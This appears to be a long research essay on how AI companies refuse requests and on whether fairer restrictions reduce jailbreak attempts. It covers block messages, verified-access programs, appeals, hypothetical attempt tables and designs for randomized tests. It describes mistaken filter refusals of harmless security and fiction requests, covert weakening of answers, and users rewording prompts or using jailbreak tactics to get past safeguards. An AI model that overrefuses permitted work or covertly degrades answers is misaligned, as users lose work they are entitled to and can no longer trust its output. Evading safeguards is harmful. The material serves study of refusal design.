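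*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block message from April 2026. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in a common piece of software. The message named the category of rule, linked to the policy, and gave the address of a form for people who do security work. That is far more information than the novelist gets from "I can't help with that", but the message also said that Helton's harmless question appeared to violate the company's policy. If a filter often makes mistakes, its block message would be better if it said that the block may be a mistake.

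Another version of the message ended with worse advice, "Try a less sensitive prompt." A developer quoted it in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. The advice encourages honest users to reword their prompts, which makes them look like people probing the filter. A link to report a mistake would lead to less rewording.

Only some reasons for a refusal give attackers useful information, although that risk is the usual objection to giving reasons at all. An attacker learns nothing new from "We don't help with this because it could let someone start an epidemic." A message that identifies the exact phrase that set off the filter helps anyone who wants to avoid the filter, so a company has good grounds to withhold it when the restriction is meant to prevent grave harm. For fictional violence, the risk is so small that the company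 could safely tell a novelist which sentence caused the problem.

Publishing a weak reason for a restriction can do more damage than giving none. When Anthropic explained its covert limits on AI development work, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes this reaction and others from people who normally side with the company. If knowledgeable readers find a reason self-serving, the company should reconsider the rule before rewording the reason.

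### Offering a permitted route

Some people have a good reason to need exactly what a restriction forbids. A security tester, for example, has to find out whether an attack works. Verified access can satisfy these users, but an explanation or partial answer will not.

Anthropic, for example, currently offers two products built on one model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic can also lift only some of the restrictions. In June, for instance, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists and keep the cybersecurity ones.

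The security side has three levels, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems, to test them | Organizations | Two weeks |
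| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | None |

Applicants for the second level must show that they do this work, with evidence such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic and the US government review the third level together. Some things stay forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

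OpenAI's nearest equivalent may be GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed as a competitor in the cybersecurity results on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can therefore ask about at least one other specialized product.

Anthropic says high demand is delaying its reviews for the Red Team level, which is some evidence that people want a permitted route. It doesn't show that the applicants would otherwise have tried to jailbreak Claude, and many would probably have switched to another model instead. When a Cursor user complained about a block in *Request blocked by Anthropic*, the reply on Cursor's forum first suggested trying a different model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and then mentioned verification.

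A permitted route also has to be easy to find. The developer of security software in *Cyber blocks* applied to Anthropic, which said to ask Cursor, but the developer found no way to apply there. The reply on the forum was that the option was still in development and would go to large business customers first. For some months, the developer had a legitimate need that Anthropic in principle wanted to serve, but no way to get access. Anthropic's October update describes a way to apply through outside platforms, so this gap may have closed.

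### What an identity check costs

A security researcher joining as an individual needs a paid plan and a physical government ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Nearly everyone in the program must also let Anthropic retain their data. The company then holds a record linking a person's legal identity to their questions about hacking. Some honest people will refuse to create such a record.

The earlier decision model can include the burden of an identity check. The novelist valued her explicit scene at 10, and a jailbreak was worth 3.8 to her after subtracting its drawbacks. If a permitted route would give her the full scene but she counts the identity check as a loss of *k*, the route is worth 10 − *k*, and she prefers it to the jailbreak as long as *k* is below 6.2. If she dreads a leak that ties her name to erotica, *k* could easily be higher than that. These numbers are invented, like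 the earlier ones, but the example shows why two companies with the same permissive rule could see different amounts of circumvention.

Identity checks also exclude people. Someone without a passport or other accepted ID can't apply, and neither can anyone on Anthropic's free plan. Independent researchers, however skilled, can get only the lowest level of access. A small testing firm without certain industry credentials needs business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers. These conditions make sense for tools that could damage a hospital or a bank, but they favor established organizations and exclude many of the curious outsiders who already test models for free.

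Governments can also close a permitted route. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026. After the US government lifted export controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organizations, so a researcher elsewhere could have met every condition and still had no access.

A company can let people who jailbreak for the challenge attack its model without letting them use the output. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request. Bounties probably appeal more to researchers than to people who jailbreak for fun, since reporting rules and contracts make it less enjoyable.

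### Adults who want adult fiction

The novelist's sex scene seems like the easiest case for verified access, because the company only needs to know her age and adults can legally read such scenes almost anywhere. But the Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its adult option several times and had no launch date for it in early September 2026. ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica still applied.

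OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced in August 2026 that the company would automatically move anyone it estimated to be under 18 to a version with stronger protections. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says the estimate is based on the topics a person discusses, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. The system can classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth.

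An age-prediction system might conceivably mistake a novelist who writes late at night about high school students for a teenager. She would then get less violence, gore, and romantic or sexual role-play than before. She would have to send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks identities, just to regain the access other adults already have.

This order of events seems likely to increase resentment. Users give up privacy for age checks now, while the benefit that might justify this to them has only been promised. OpenAI has a strong reason to protect children first, and it would deserve criticism if it launched the adult option before it could tell who was an adult. But it could reduce the resentment by giving adults something in return for verifying their age, even if that were only a slightly less cautious approach to fiction.

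### Announcing a switch to a weaker model

Fable 5 switches to a weaker Opus model and shows the user a notice, which is a form of partial compliance by the product as a whole. The switch makes little difference for many requests. Someone asking about a blood test probably gets an equally good answer from Opus, so a jailbreak would gain them almost nothing, but a professional who needs the stronger model's abilities loses much more.

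The notice matters because hidden limits on AI development work drew a backlash, which Goldman says began within hours of the release. By Anthropic's estimate, the limits would have affected only about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Many critics also opposed the restriction itself, so we can't tell from the backlash how much of the anger a notice would have prevented.

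Secretly weakening a few answers makes users doubt many others, which helps to explain why such a small share upset so many people. In a million requests, 0.03% is only 300, but if 2% of the other answers are poor for ordinary reasons, about 20,000 more answers could look suspicious. The users who received them can't tell whether theirs were weakened too. A visible switch removes that doubt for everyone whose answer wasn't switched, provided they believe the company announces every switch.

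An attacker who gets an honest notice learns at once that the classifier caught the request, and can start changing it. Secretly weakening the answer would give the attacker no clear signal, which is the best argument for doing it, but a developer with a legitimate project could waste days on the same bad answer. For most restrictions, the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh its benefits. Where the potential harm is grave, a company can limit what the notice reveals by naming the general subject but not the trigger, and it can watch for people who keep trying after several notices.

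Notices also need to reach people who use the model through another company's app. Willison quotes Anthropic's promise that developers would get a reason with each flagged request. A developer who builds a writing tool on Claude could pass that reason on to the novelist or show her only a generic error. Anthropic can't fully control what developers do, but it could require them to show users the reason.

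### Hearing appeals

Most existing appeals are too slow to help a novelist with a single blocked chapter. A second review within seconds would help, perhaps by a slower, more accurate classifier that reads the whole conversation. If that classifier allows the request, the model can write the chapter.

Appeals work better when a decision has lasting effects and the user can offer evidence. An adult whom OpenAI has classified as a teenager can prove their age with one document. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its security program reapply after seven days and recommends that they provide stronger evidence. Neither company promises to explain every mistake, but both give users a specific way to challenge the decision.

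When two companies share a product, each can blame the other. The reply on the Cursor forum was correct that the error came from Anthropic's filter and that Cursor couldn't change the decision, but this didn't help the user. The company whose filter blocks a request should accept the appeal itself, even if the user was working in another company's product.

There is little evidence that appeals reduce circumvention, and the Twitter survey adds little because it found only a weak link between fairness and behavior. A better reason to offer appeals is that they reveal errors, which the company can then fix for people who never complain. Appeals alone give a distorted picture because only the most persistent users file them, so a company could also have staff review 400 randomly chosen blocked requests. If 272 of them (68%) were legitimate, the true share would probably be between 63% and 73%,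 a range narrow enough to show whether the filter needs urgent work.

Malicious users can appeal too, and could use the answers to learn what the filter blocks. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how many quick reviews each account gets, and by sending appeals about the most dangerous subjects to human reviewers instead of answering them automatically. Biologists, who already get more than their share of mistaken refusals, would then wait longer for a decision.

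### Who remains after the improvements

Suppose a company refuses 100,000 people in a month. The figures below are hypothetical, and each person who tries to get around the refusal tries only once. The last column shows what happens if the company halves its mistaken refusals by improving its filter.

| Why the person met a refusal | People | Share who try | Attempts | Attempts after the improvement |
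|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company made a mistake | 70,000 | 10% | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| They reject the rule | 25,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| They are hobbyists | 4,000 | 80% | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| They intend harm | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 16,000 | 12,500 |

Attempts fall by 22%, which helps the company and, even more, the 35,000 people who now get what they asked for. The number of malicious attempts doesn't change, so their share of the total rises from 5% to 6.4%. A manager who looked only at that percentage might think the improvement had attracted more malicious users.

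Suppose the company also changes an unpopular rule, which halves the 5,000 attempts by people who reject it. The total falls to 10,000, of which 8% are malicious. If investigators can examine 1,000 randomly chosen attempts a month, they will find about 50 malicious ones at the start, 64 after the first change and 80 after the second. The fairer restrictions let the same team find 60% more malicious attempts, even though no malicious users have stopped trying.

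Whether the remaining attempts succeed depends on the safeguards, not on how the other users feel about the company. If the filter lets through 10% of malicious attempts, 80 people get dangerous help, and if it lets through 1%, eight do.

If the company had just made the filter less sensitive, some malicious users would have gotten an answer the first time they asked. The table would then have shown fewer malicious attempts to get around the filter because those users no longer needed to.

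For the novelist's chapters, the 3,500 people who no longer need a jailbreak matter most, and the company can be permissive. For pathogens, it should judge its restriction by what happens to the 800. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before people use them at scale. That requires strong filters and people to investigate what the filters flag, and the investigators will work faster when the filters flag fewer novelists.

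## How to test whether a fairer restriction reduces circumvention

Suppose a company explains its restrictions better and strengthens its filter in the same month, and successful jailbreaks fall by 60%. The explanation may have had no effect, because the number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Before the changes, 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate would produce 100 successes. If the new filter cut the success rate to 2%, successes would fall to 40 even if attempts doubled to 2,000.

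To measure demand, researchers have to record what people do after a refusal, whether or not it works.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Share of refused users who try to get around the refusal within 30 days | Falls if the keenest users leave |
| Repeated attempts | Share who try three or more times | Can rise when a filter improves, because more attempts fail |
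| Appeals | Share who use the official route | A rise may be good news |
| Switching | Share who take the request to another provider or model | The company's own logs don't record it |
| Quitting | Share who don't come back within 30 days | People also leave for other reasons |

Each share should include everyone the company refused at the start, even those who have since left. Switching is the hardest to measure, and researchers will probably have to ask people about it.

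Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs to study whether refusals make users quit. Models reply with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did in the two cases, for 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

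Of the non-blank messages sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. After an answer, only 6.5% used such tactics. This gap doesn't prove that refusals cause jailbreaks, because Kireyev didn't match the requests for this comparison, and people who ask for riskier things may jailbreak more anyway. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank and got the model to reply again, which software that looks for jailbreak phrases would miss.

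### When an innocent question looks like an attack

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and, when the model refuses, explains that the question is for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations in which innocent users reacted to unhelpful replies by explaining their purpose, rewording the request or objecting that they weren't trying to scam anyone, though a malicious user might write the same things.

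Honest users have good reason to persist. The 14 models that Zheng, Morgan and colleagues tested provided between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed at first, and between 37% and 75% over conversations in which the user clarified the purpose.

Counting these follow-ups as attacks can reverse a test's result. When a refusal includes a reason, honest people know what to clarify, so more of them will rephrase. Suppose the company's software flags 90% of real jailbreak attempts and wrongly flags 30% of innocent rephrasings. The figures are invented, and each column covers 1,000 refused users.

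| | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who innocently rephrase | 60 | 100 |
| People who try a jailbreak | 40 | 30 |
| Innocent people flagged | 18 | 30 |
| Jailbreakers flagged | 36 | 27 |
| "Attempts" the company counts | 54 | 57 |

The company's count of jailbreaking rose even though actual jailbreaking fell by a quarter. To avoid this error, human reviewers should check a sample of the messages without knowing which refusal each user saw. They should separate repeated requests, added context and attempts to defeat the restriction. They still won't be able to tell whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one, and a refusal that gives a detailed reason may teach some people which false claim to make.

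People also repeat requests that were not refused. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user who had received a list of ideas for phone wallpaper prompts sent the same request again with "Best" added. Researchers therefore need to know how often people repeat a request after an ordinary answer before they attribute repetition to a refusal.

### A randomized test, step by step

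The novelist's explicit scene makes a good test case, because a company could safely let verified adults have it.

1. Choose one restriction and keep it fixed, so that the model refuses the same requests in every group.
2. At the first refusal, assign each person at random to one of the five groups below, and keep them there for later refusals.
3. Ask a random part of each group how legitimate the restriction seems.
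4. Record all five outcomes for 30 days.
5. Compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who ignored the message or left.

| Group | What a refused user sees |
|---|---|
| Control | A short refusal and a neutral sentence about continuing the chat |
| Reason | The same refusal and the true reason for the rule |
| Tone | A more respectful refusal of similar length, with no reason |
| Appeal | The control message and a button that requests a second review |
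| Permitted route | The control message and a link to a service that writes such scenes for verified adults, with no explanation |

Nahar and colleagues added the reason to a standard refusal sentence, which is a good way to vary only the reason. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) offers a model for testing tone. It compares chatbot feedback in different styles, including direct and polite ones, and measures reactance. But its participants only imagined wanting something the chatbot advised against, such as a salty meal, whereas this test would follow people who really wanted the scene.

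The last group lets researchers separate the effect of legitimacy from that of convenience. In the earlier inequality, a good reason should raise *M*, the user's reluctance to break the rule, while the link raises *V*, the value of the best permitted alternative. If the link reduces attempts and the reason doesn't, people mostly wanted the scene and cared little about the justification. The link could also make the company look more reasonable, so researchers should ask this group about legitimacy too.

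The effect of the appeal button is harder to interpret, because a successful appeal gives the user the scene as well as a hearing. Researchers can partly separate the two by counting how often people try to get around the restriction before their appeal is decided.

The questions about legitimacy should cover the judgments behind it (harm, authority, accuracy and respect). Only some participants should get these questions, because being asked about fairness may change what someone does next.

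Researchers should assign each person, rather than each account, to one version of the restriction. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments that assigned people this way on the gaming platform Roblox, using the company's own system for detecting accounts that belong to the same person. In the first, 511,304 users who had broken a rule were suspended for either an hour or a day. After the one-hour suspensions had ended, users still serving the one-day suspension were 33% less likely to reoffend than the other group. The difference would have been 100% if the suspension had kept them off the platform, so many were probably using another account. If a study of AI restrictions assigned accounts separately, a jailbreaker with two accounts could likewise see two different refusals, which would distort the comparison.

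### How many people the test needs

The formula for comparing two percentages, as Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give it, is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where:

- *n* is the number of people in each group
- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who try to get around the refusal in the two groups
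- *z*₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference in either direction
- *z*₂ is 0.842, which gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size

Suppose 4% of the control group try to get around the refusal and the company hopes to lower this to 3%. Then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

The test needs about 5,300 refused users per group, or 10,600 for a single comparison. The number changes quickly with the assumptions.

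| Assumption | Refused users per group |
|---|---|
| Attempts fall from 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| The same, but researchers lose track of 10% of users | 5,900 |
| The same, but four groups are each compared with the control | 7,500 |
| Attempts fall from 4% to 3.5% | 22,700 |
| Attempts fall from 4% to 3.72% | 74,300 |

The second row divides the number by the share of people who will remain, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) advise in *Statistical primer*. The third uses a stricter threshold because making four comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm. All five groups together would then need about 37,600 people.

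A starting rate of 4% is reasonable but may be a little high. Kireyev's 13 combinations include about 22,200 refused conversations, and about 3,000 of them continued. If people used jailbreak tactics in the next message in 20% of the continued conversations, that would be under 3% of all refused conversations, although more people might try later.

The hoped-for fall of a full percentage point is more doubtful. It would be a 25% reduction, whereas over the whole Roblox experiment, day-long suspensions reduced reoffending by only 6.7% compared with hour-long ones. If a better explanation reduces circumvention by about 7%, as the last row of the table assumes, a test with 5,300 people per group will probably miss the effect. A large AI company could find the 74,300 refused users per group needed to detect it, but most university researchers couldn't.

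Counting conversations instead of people makes a test look more precise than it is, because one persistent user can supply dozens of conversations. For the GPT-3.5 group with the blank messages, Kireyev found that allowing for repeat users made the margin of error 6.55 times as wide, so the nearly 30,000 conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones. Ignoring the repeat users would have made an inconclusive result look statistically significant.

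### Asking people whether they broke a rule

A company's logs can't show whether someone jailbroke a rival's model, and people may not admit it in a survey. Researchers have two ways to encourage or protect honest answers.

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *Digital Piracy and the Perception of Price Fairness* describes how it worked in the survey of Polish e-book customers. Each person says whether they have broken the rule and estimates how many others will admit to it. Suppose 30% of users admit to a jailbreak, but the typical prediction was 20%. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

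- "Yes" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
- "No" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

People also earn points for accurate predictions, and a higher total gives them a better chance of a prize. They can expect to score higher by answering honestly because they treat their own behavior as evidence about others. Someone who jailbreaks will usually think jailbreaking is more common than other people think it is, and so expects "yes" answers to be more common than predicted. Someone who has never tried it expects this of "no" answers. The incentive made little difference to the e-book customers' answers, perhaps because they had little to hide or because a prize of about €12.50 was too small to matter.

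A list experiment doesn't ask people about the sensitive item directly, so nobody, including the researchers, can tell which participants have done it. Researchers give half the participants a list of four harmless activities, such as using a chatbot to plan a meal, and ask only *how many* they have done. The other half get the same list plus "tried to get around a chatbot's refusal". If the first half average 1.80 activities and the second half 1.98, about 18% have tried to get around a refusal.

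This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a direct question to all 2,000. A list experiment can show that direct answers greatly understate jailbreaking, but it couldn't detect a fall from 4% to 3%.

### When a provider changes a rule

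Companies often change a rule without running an experiment. Researchers can still compare people affected by the change with similar people who aren't, much as the NBC study used shows that stayed on iTunes for comparison. Suppose a company starts to allow explicit fiction for verified adults in one country and keeps its ban in another. The figures for this example are invented and show circumvention attempts per 1,000 people who were using the service before the change.

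| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new rule | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Country with the old rule | 36 | 33 | −3 |

Attempts fell slightly even where the rule stayed the same, so the best estimate of the new rule's effect is a fall of 9 per 1,000, not 12. This assumes that attempts would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can check whether attempts rose and fell together in the two countries over the previous six months or so, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

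A new model can ruin the comparison if it arrives in one country first or matters more to users there, because people's reactions to refusals can differ a lot between models. Kireyev estimated that a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 17.4 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Some of the difference between versions may reflect changes in who was using them, which would also ruin a before-and-after study.

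Displacement can distort the comparison in both countries. If the ten most eager jailbreakers out of every 1,000 users leave for an open-weight model, recorded attempts will fall even though those ten want the forbidden output as much as ever. Some people in the second country may also find a way to use the service as if they were in the first, so the change would affect the comparison group too.

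Even a perfect comparison couldn't show whether any drop in circumvention came from the new rule being fairer or from it allowing the scenes people wanted. To isolate the effect of legitimacy, the company would have to keep the same rule in one country and change only the explanation.

### Protecting the people in the test

A test never needs to release dangerous content. For restrictions on pathogens, the company can vary the reason it gives for a refusal, or the tone, while the model still refuses every dangerous request and the filters stay at full strength. The test should leave out the permitted route, or offer it only to people who have already qualified for verified access.

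CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime prevention programs, describes a way to study attempts to get something researchers can't supply. Researchers in Australia built a real fitness website with fake ads for "barely legal" pornography. Men who clicked on an ad were randomly assigned to see a warning or no warning. Anyone who then tried to enter the pornography site saw a notice about routine maintenance, so the researchers could count attempts without showing anyone the material.

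Those men didn't know they were in a study and hadn't consented. An AI company has less excuse, because it can tell users that it tests different refusal messages and let them opt out. Afterward it can explain what it tested, as Zheng and colleagues did in a debriefing statement. It should also promise not to use survey answers to ban anyone. Every reason it gives for a refusal should be true.

Some people shouldn't be in the test. Gleason and colleagues excluded children under 13 and the most serious violations. A company testing refusals about explicit fiction should exclude everyone under 18, and no company should randomly assign a curt refusal to someone in a mental health crisis. If one message clearly leads to more dangerous attempts, the company should stop using it before the test's planned end.

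### What existing experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to have varied the fairness of an AI refusal and then counted jailbreak attempts. A few experiments have tested parts of the idea in other settings.

The closest experiment took place on Facebook. Researchers randomly chose some users whose posts the company had removed and sent them a message emphasizing that its procedures were fair. These users were less likely to break the rules again than users who got no message. This supports the legitimacy account, but any message might have had this effect by reminding people that Facebook was watching. Sending the comparison group a neutral message, like the one for the control group above, would have helped to rule that out.

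Warnings have worked in the short term. In the first Australian experiment that CrimeSolutions describes, 48% of the men who saw a warning about possible arrest tried to enter the site, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning. Each group had only about 100 men, and this comparison tested deterrence. The researchers also tried messages about harm. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* later compared threats with encouragement to seek therapy in an experiment with 474 men. That design is close to what a test of AI refusals needs, because it changes the reason people are given and keeps the forbidden material the same.

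Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested different reasons on a far larger scale. They worked with a dark web search engine, where over 3 million searches in 140 days included terms linked to child sexual abuse material. Each search triggered a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help program. Every message that gave a reason led more people to follow the link than a neutral message did, and one about harm was the most effective. This suggests the reason can affect whether people take a permitted route, even when they are looking for abuse material. But people who followed the link may have kept searching.

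The best evidence on the wording of AI refusals comes from Kireyev's logs. With one version of GPT-4, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Refusal length was not randomly assigned, and people who keep chatting may be trying to get around the refusal, so the smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that long refusals work better.

### Results that would count against legitimacy

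Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they see the data, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterward.

| Perceived legitimacy | Attempts | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with a reason | Fall | Supports the legitimacy account |
| Rises with a reason | Don't change | Counts against it |
| Doesn't change | Fall with a reason | Something else worked, such as a belief that trying was pointless |
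| Doesn't change | Fall only with the permitted route | Convenience mattered more |
| Doesn't change | Don't change | The reason was unconvincing, so the account wasn't tested |

The second row would be the strongest evidence against the idea that legitimacy reduces circumvention, because people would have come to believe that the rule was justified and that the company had the right to make it, yet still tried to break it just as often. The first row would support the idea but not prove it, since a reason could both raise legitimacy and discourage people in some other way. The support would be stronger if attempts fell most under the messages that raised legitimacy most.

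A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough to show that attempts "don't change". With 7,500 people per group and identical attempt rates of 4%, the data would rule out a fall of more than about 0.6 percentage points, but not a 7% reduction (about 0.3 points). A company could then conclude that a better explanation won't remove much of the demand for circumvention, but not that it has no effect.
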